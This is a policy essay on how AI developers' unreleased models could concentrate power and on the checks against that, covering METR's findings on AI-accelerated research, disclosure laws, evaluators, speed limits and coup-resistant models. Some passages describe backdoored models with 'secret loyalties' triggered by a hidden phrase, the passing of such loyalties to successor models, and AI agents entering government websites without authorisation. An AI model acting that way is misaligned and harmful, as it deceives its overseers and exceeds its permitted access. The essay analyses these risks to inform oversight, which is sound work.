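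*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share is right and the effects are additive, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1 when progress is twice as fast as before. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace. The table applies the same 80% to METR's lower and higher figures.

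| Speed compared with the old pace | Speed without AI's help | Progress that AI adds in a year, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 9.6 |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 19.2 |

Only part of this extra progress can come from withheld models, because Anthropic's staff also use models that the company sells, and researchers elsewhere may get similar help from those or from open models. To find out how much exclusive access contributes, METR would need to compare how fast the same staff work with the best unreleased model and with the best released one.

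Outsiders cannot check much of this themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate commercial reason, and perhaps a good safety reason if a competitor is reckless. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead, and it withholds evidence that would show the public how fast the company is pulling ahead.

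### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reaches it if it builds a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

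On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the overall pace of its work and the models it expected to build, rather than on what its existing models had done. The day before, it had released Mythos 5.2 and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold by itself. The two judgments are compatible because a company can expect its next models to speed up research more than its current ones do.

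A company should have more time to prepare if a forecast is enough to meet the threshold. Benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for them will always react late. Anthropic acknowledged in the same series of filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

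Some people think Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's published findings that way in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

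METR saw more of Anthropic's report than the public did. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Someone who read only the public version would have underestimated how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor of 2.

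Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop using AI for research. It plans to improve security, check more thoroughly whether its models behave as intended, and have outsiders review its risk reports. It also plans to record critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This could catch an executive who tried to train a model to have secret loyalties, which is one of Forethought's main fears. It would work only if the executive could not switch off the monitoring or dismiss whoever received the warning.

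A developer of open models that adopted the same security measures would have to stop publishing its best weights, but it could still use the withheld model to build the next one. A threshold for AI research could therefore widen the gap even if every developer obeyed it.

### Why private use can protect the public

The best reason for a developer to use a model before releasing it is to give defenders time to fix flaws. Suppose a software team using the model takes 60 days to repair a flaw and distribute the update, while an attacker using it takes 5 days to exploit the flaw. If both get the model on the same day, users are exposed for 55 days. If the team gets it 90 days earlier, users who install the update are protected from that flaw before the attacker starts.

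In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They hoped to use what they called in their letter "the defenders' window" (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). OpenAI took the same approach with its Astra model, initially limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). If these companies had published the weights immediately, defenders would have had no such window.

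Testing unreleased models also uncovers dangers that already exist. The weaknesses announced in December were always in the mathematics, and a hostile government might have found them first. The companies' statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing replacements for its old ones.

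Developers have also accepted some limits on their own use. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to both their internal models and the ones they sell, to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards do restrict withheld models, but the companies decide how strict to make them and could presumably exempt their own security researchers.

METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have also been more than a formality. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, which METR thought offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were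 low. That agreement is more credible because METR had publicly criticised the earlier report.

This is a strong defence of giving some people early access, but a weaker one of letting the developer choose them, since a public body with the expertise could grant access just as early. The defence also depends on the developer telling defenders what it finds. Project Glasswing turned out well largely because Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired.

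### Whether anyone has used the advantage to gain power

None of these cases is a power grab. Anthropic gave other companies access to a model it could have kept to itself, and paid for much of their use. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses instead of exploiting them. Anthropic used AI to speed up its research, as many companies are trying to do, and let outsiders study the results. The US government restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within three weeks.

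However, the public knows about these cases mostly because the companies chose to disclose them. A company that was misusing a withheld model would not announce it, so the lack of known abuses is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some leading developer is secretly using a model to gain political power, and a 20% chance that outsiders would discover such use within a year. After a year without any discovery, the chance of secret use would still be about 4%. If outsiders had a 90% chance of discovering it, that figure would fall to about 0.5%. Better oversight would therefore make an honest company easier to trust.

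The cases do show how much can depend on a few people. Anthropic decided which companies could search their software with Mythos Preview, and the Commerce Department later decided when its successor could return. Control within a company can also rest with a few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock market filing that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share, and that they and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If the founders' intentions changed, these arrangements would give them exclusive use of whatever the company had withheld.

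Open models would check some of these advantages better than others. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people could download GLM-5.3 and use it to search for many of the same kinds of flaws. An open model might eventually rediscover the cryptographic weaknesses too. A lead in research is harder to reduce, because few people who download a model have the computing power to build a better one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

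## Checks that do not need open weights

If open models can't limit whoever holds the strongest AI, something else has to. Other people could have comparable closed models, inspectors could watch what the holder does, someone could have the authority to stop the holder, or the law could slow the holder down. Parts of all four checks already exist, mostly as promises by the companies. Governments would have to enforce most of these checks, which is a problem when the holder is a government.

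### Spreading capability without publishing weights

When several companies have similar models, each can limit the others. If one exploited a flaw in widely used software, its rivals could find and fix the flaw, and customers who no longer trusted the company could leave. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If ability doubles every 3.6 months, a company two months ahead has models only about 1.5 times as capable as its rival's.

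But a rival protects the public only if it wants to. Five companies that compete for customers may all want weaker labour laws and use their models to lobby for them. Forethought considers a coup much more likely when only one project is at the frontier, but still sees a serious risk when there are several, because executives or officials could exploit their positions. American developers also answer to the same government. In June one order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and a similar order could cover every American company at once.

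A developer can also let chosen outsiders use a model whose weights it keeps private, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan supports giving trusted defenders access to strong tools, partly because OpenAI doubts that advanced hacking ability will stay with a few American laboratories for long. These programmes mainly serve people who protect computers. Forethought proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent parties, which could include courts and legislatures. A court could check the arguments of the developer's lawyers with the same model the lawyers use, and a legislature could use it to look for loopholes in a bill.

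The developer can easily take such access away, because it chooses the users and can cut them off when they become a nuisance. A parliamentary committee investigating the developer would also have to send its questions to the developer's own computers. An independent host could run a copy for the committee, but that would give thieves a second place to steal the weights from.

Governments can also protect themselves when they buy AI. Forethought recommends that they use several independent providers for critical systems, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Suppose an army has 1,000 autonomous drones, and one supplier has secretly trained its model to obey the supplier's chief executive. If that supplier provides every drone, the executive controls all of them. If it is one of four equal suppliers, the executive controls 250, and the army still has 750.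 Even 250 might be too many if they could disable the rest before anyone reacted. If all four suppliers built on the same developer's model, the army would be no safer than with one supplier.

### What developers have to disclose

People can't object to a use of AI that they don't know about. Three sets of rules now require, or will soon require, the largest developers to disclose some information about their models.

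| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers disclose | Time limit for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report on each new frontier model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers | 72 hours |
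| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act | A safety framework and a report on each of the most capable models, both for the European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. The EU's AI Act is a more serious threat, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

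Under all three sets of rules, the public would learn more about a model that might help someone make a virus than about one that helps its owner win an election. California's definition of catastrophic risk is based on deaths, injuries and property damage. The EU code comes closer to covering the second kind of model because it includes harmful manipulation. But the AI Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. A company that never sold its best model could therefore avoid much of the Act.

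Amodei, whose company supported transparency laws, wrote in June that such measures "are not enough". *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November he proposed that companies should also assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or start using one internally. Inspectors would then learn about a model before it gave its owner any advantage.

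### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

A written report contains only what the company chose to put in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed in September to hosting such evaluators and has begun working with some. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where officials examine a bank's books on its premises.

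METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can find things a company would rather not publicize. Its November finding about the speed of Anthropic's research led to the ABC News headline *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and a company that planned to misuse a model could choose not to invite anyone.

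Most evaluators test what a model can do. To detect an attempt to gain power, they would also need to know who is using the model and for what. Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power. If a third of the computing power for an unreleased model went to a project run from the chief executive's office, and nobody would explain the project, that would be a better warning than a benchmark score.

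Employees may notice such a project first. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and requires an anonymous channel for internal reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to handle the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who found the model planning a political campaign would have to rely on general employment law, which may offer little protection if the campaign was legal. Whistleblowing will also become less likely as AI replaces employees.

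In September six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord would then be much more useful, because outside auditors could enter companies that didn't want them.

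### Who can refuse

Stopping an abuse takes someone with the authority to block a model, as well as knowledge of the abuse. That authority has to cover internal use as well as sales, since a company can use a model it isn't allowed to sell. Amodei's June proposal for mandatory testing concerned deployment. According to Parekh, Amodei's November version would also let the government or licensed testers block internal training. This is a large change, because a regulator could then keep a dangerous model from its own developer.

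OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. So a capability threshold can restrict the developer as well as the public. But these restrictions did not limit what OpenAI's leaders could ask the model to do once the security requirements were met.

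The same leaders can also accept or reject the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, while a committee of the board oversees their decisions. A board is a useful check if it can block a release and the executives can't replace it. OpenAI's history shows how hard that is to achieve. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust that helps oversee the company. Meta plans to let independent directors approve its safety criteria, and their power would be tested in the same way the first time they refused something Zuckerberg badly wanted.

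A public regulator would be more independent of the company but would need people who understand the models. In June OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI, the US government's testing centre, so that it could evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI was improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the proposal for presenting its requirements as an unordered list, when some must be met before others. For instance, a government can't usefully compare two companies' safety reports until it has decided what both must measure.

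### Models that refuse their owners

Forethought wants AI systems to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials can. Developers would add rules against helping with a coup to the document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. The rules would require the model to obey the law. A model that does AI research would also have to refuse to weaken security or to secretly train its successors to serve one person or group (a "secret loyalty").

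A rule to follow the law needs a ranking of who may instruct the model, and some explicit prohibitions covering things legislators haven't yet thought of. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots obey the head of state. In another, a company trains its AI engineers to carry out any legal instruction. No law clearly forbids training a model to favour the chief executive, so the AI engineers do so when asked.

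Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its rules away. This familiar argument against publishing weights applies equally to the people who keep them. Many companies also have versions of their models without safeguards, which researchers use for testing. Forethought recommends security strong enough to keep even senior executives from using those versions without permission. Companies could do this by requiring two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's loyalties, and by keeping a record that neither can delete.

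An audit for secret loyalties is harder than an ordinary safety test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly except when a prompt contains one unusual phrase, and an auditor's random question has a one in ten million chance of containing it. An auditor who asks 10,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of finding the loyalty. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals in this way. Forethought therefore recommends examining the training data and the code as well as the finished model. An auditor who doesn't guess the phrase could still notice 5,000 training examples that nobody can account for.

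The auditors also have to start early. If an executive makes the AI that writes the training code secretly loyal to them, that AI could pass the loyalty on to later models without any human knowing. An auditor who trusted the previous model might then find nothing wrong with each new one. Forethought warns that detection will be especially difficult when a company's technology is far ahead of its inspectors'.

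### How Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down in 2026

All these checks take time to set up, and there would be more time if the leading developer slowed down. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some of their work in the second half of 2026, though mainly because they feared losing control of their models.

OpenAI moved first, announcing the restrictions on its work with Astra on August 7. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for slowing down more broadly: the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents had entered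 government websites without authorisation. A few days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company would eventually like this to be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power require.

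On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work.

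Amodei also proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14 for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He calls the shorter wait an experiment that may be expanded.

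Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. This could have the opposite effect on the balance of power from a delay to training, which holds back the company along with everyone else. If a company stops releasing models but keeps using them, its private lead grows.

### How a slower leader narrows the gap

At the current rate of progress, a leader three months ahead of open models has an advantage of about 1.8 times. If the leader loses six weeks while open developers continue at their old pace, the lag shrinks to about seven weeks and the advantage to about 1.4 times, without anyone publishing the leader's weights.

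If open models have stopped at a safety threshold, slowing the leader makes the gap grow more slowly but can't narrow it. A year after crossing the threshold, a leader that had lost six weeks of progress would be 7.7 times ahead instead of 10. The leader would be 3.2 times ahead if a law halved its pace for the whole year.

The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on whether one leading company slows down or all of them do. Suppose companies A and B are level, and open models are three months behind both.

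| Who loses six weeks | Lead of the best closed model over open models | Lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.8 times | None |
| Only A | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| A and B | 1.4 times | None |

If only company A slows down, company B takes the lead, so the public is no closer to the frontier. The public's gap would narrow only if A had been well ahead of everyone else. A also becomes a weaker check on B, and if A was the more careful company, a less careful one now leads.

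Anthropic's delay was largely one-sided. Constantin points out that the day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI's pauses came at other times. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, but that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. Each company does better if the others slow down and it doesn't, which is why Amodei wants a law. It would also block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless a model's safety and security had improved to match.

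An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so a long slowdown could use up the lead. Amodei wants to prevent this with tighter export controls and an international agreement. But the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so controls that held those companies back would also hold back open models. The leader's advantage over the public might then stay the same despite the slowdown. People who want open models to catch up and people who want democracies to stay ahead of China can therefore both support a speed limit but disagree about the export controls that go with it.

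### What a waiting period would do

At today's pace, a 14-day wait for a new model sets researchers back only slightly. Suppose the new model lets them work 20% faster than the old one. If they must keep using the old one for 14 more days, they lose just under three days' worth of progress at the old pace. With a 90-day wait, they would lose 18 days' worth.

The wait would matter far more if AI could build its own successors, for example if each model could design and train a better one in 10 days and older models were too weak to contribute anything during the wait.

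| Waiting period | Days per generation | Generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37 |
| 14 days | 24 | 15 |
| 60 days | 70 | 5 |
| 90 days | 100 | 4 |

The rule therefore has the most effect when it is most needed. Even the 14-day wait would more than halve the number of generations. In practice, older models could do some of the work, so the limit would be looser than the table suggests. A company could also improve a model in many small steps and argue that none was significant enough to start a waiting period.

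The speed limit also applies only to research that makes future models more capable. Anthropic may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day. A chief executive could use it for lobbying or a takeover bid without breaking the rule.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is waiting. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, describes readers who doubted OpenAI's reason for its two-week pause because, from outside, a pause for safety looks the same as a training run that went badly. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. An embedded evaluator could check the records of what each model worked on, so a speed limit probably won't be much use without evaluators.

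### If a company's executives hold the only such model

Suppose a few executives control a model that is a year ahead of any other, which is a tenfold lead by the earlier calculation. They have told nobody how capable it is, and they want to use it to become too powerful for any government to regulate.

Rival developers can't help much, because by assumption they have nothing comparable. A speed limit would have made such a lead less likely, but it can't remove a lead that already exists. The executives could cancel any outsider's access unless a law or contract prevented them.

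The other checks still have a good chance of working, because the executives depend on a country they don't yet control. They need electricity, buildings and chips, and the police can arrest them. A government that found out early could switch off the data centres. But it might find out too late, so what outsiders know matters most in this case. Evaluators who can see how the company uses its computing power could raise the alarm, and so could an employee with a safe way to report. A regulator that has to approve training as well as release would know about the model before it was finished.

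The executives' best response would be to use the government instead of fighting it. They could offer the model to the president in exchange for protection from the regulators, and the case would then be one of the executives and the president working together.

### If the government holds it

A head of state who controls the strongest model can evade several of these checks or use them against opponents. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a president could tell it to approve the government's own model. Officials could exempt military work from a speed limit, or order companies to stop serving the opposition. State and European laws do little to prevent this. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

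More checks don't help if one person can remove them all. Suppose three inspectors each have a 50% chance of stopping an abuse. If they act independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds. If the president can dismiss all three with one order, that chance could be close to zero.

| Check | Against a company's executives | Against a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Useful if they are close behind | Weak at home, where the government can give them orders, and stronger abroad |
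| Vetted access | Executives can cancel it unless the law protects it | Useful to courts and legislatures that control their own copy |
| Evaluators and whistleblowers | Strong, if they can alert the government | Useful if they can report to the legislature or the press |
| Power to block a model | Strong, if it covers internal use | Weak if the head of state appoints the people who have it |
| Models trained to refuse | Weak if executives can retrain them | Useful if the supplier controls the training and resists pressure |
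| Several military suppliers | Limits what one corrupt supplier can do | Useful if no single person commands all the systems |
| Speed limits | Make a large lead less likely | Weak if the government can exempt itself |

The checks most likely to survive are those controlled by someone other than the head of state. Forethought gives two examples that a leader cannot remove alone: government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. If the supplier built a model to refuse illegal surveillance and the government had no access to the weights, officials would have to persuade or force the supplier to change the model, which would take time and let more people know about the attempt.

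Legislative oversight requires technical experts who work for the legislature, so Forethought wants to build technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive. Legislators can't question a defence minister properly about a military model if the only people who understand it work for the minister. Legislators can refuse to fund a model, provided they know it exists. Courts could forbid a particular use, although in one of Forethought's scenarios judges under pressure from a head of state allow loyal AI to replace officials.

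Governments can also choose not to merge the leading developers into one national project. Forethought advises against such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and wants any plan for one to include protections against a coup. A merger might make it easier to protect the weights from foreign spies, but it would also remove the domestic rivals and put every remaining evaluator under the same employer.

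Forethought accepts that a determined leader might still remove many of these protections. But it expects some leaders to consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, so even imperfect checks could prevent an attempt. It also argues that powerful people have reason to agree to these checks early, before any of them knows who will end up with the strongest model. For example, a president who expects a rival to take over in two years has reason to limit what the next president can do with that model.
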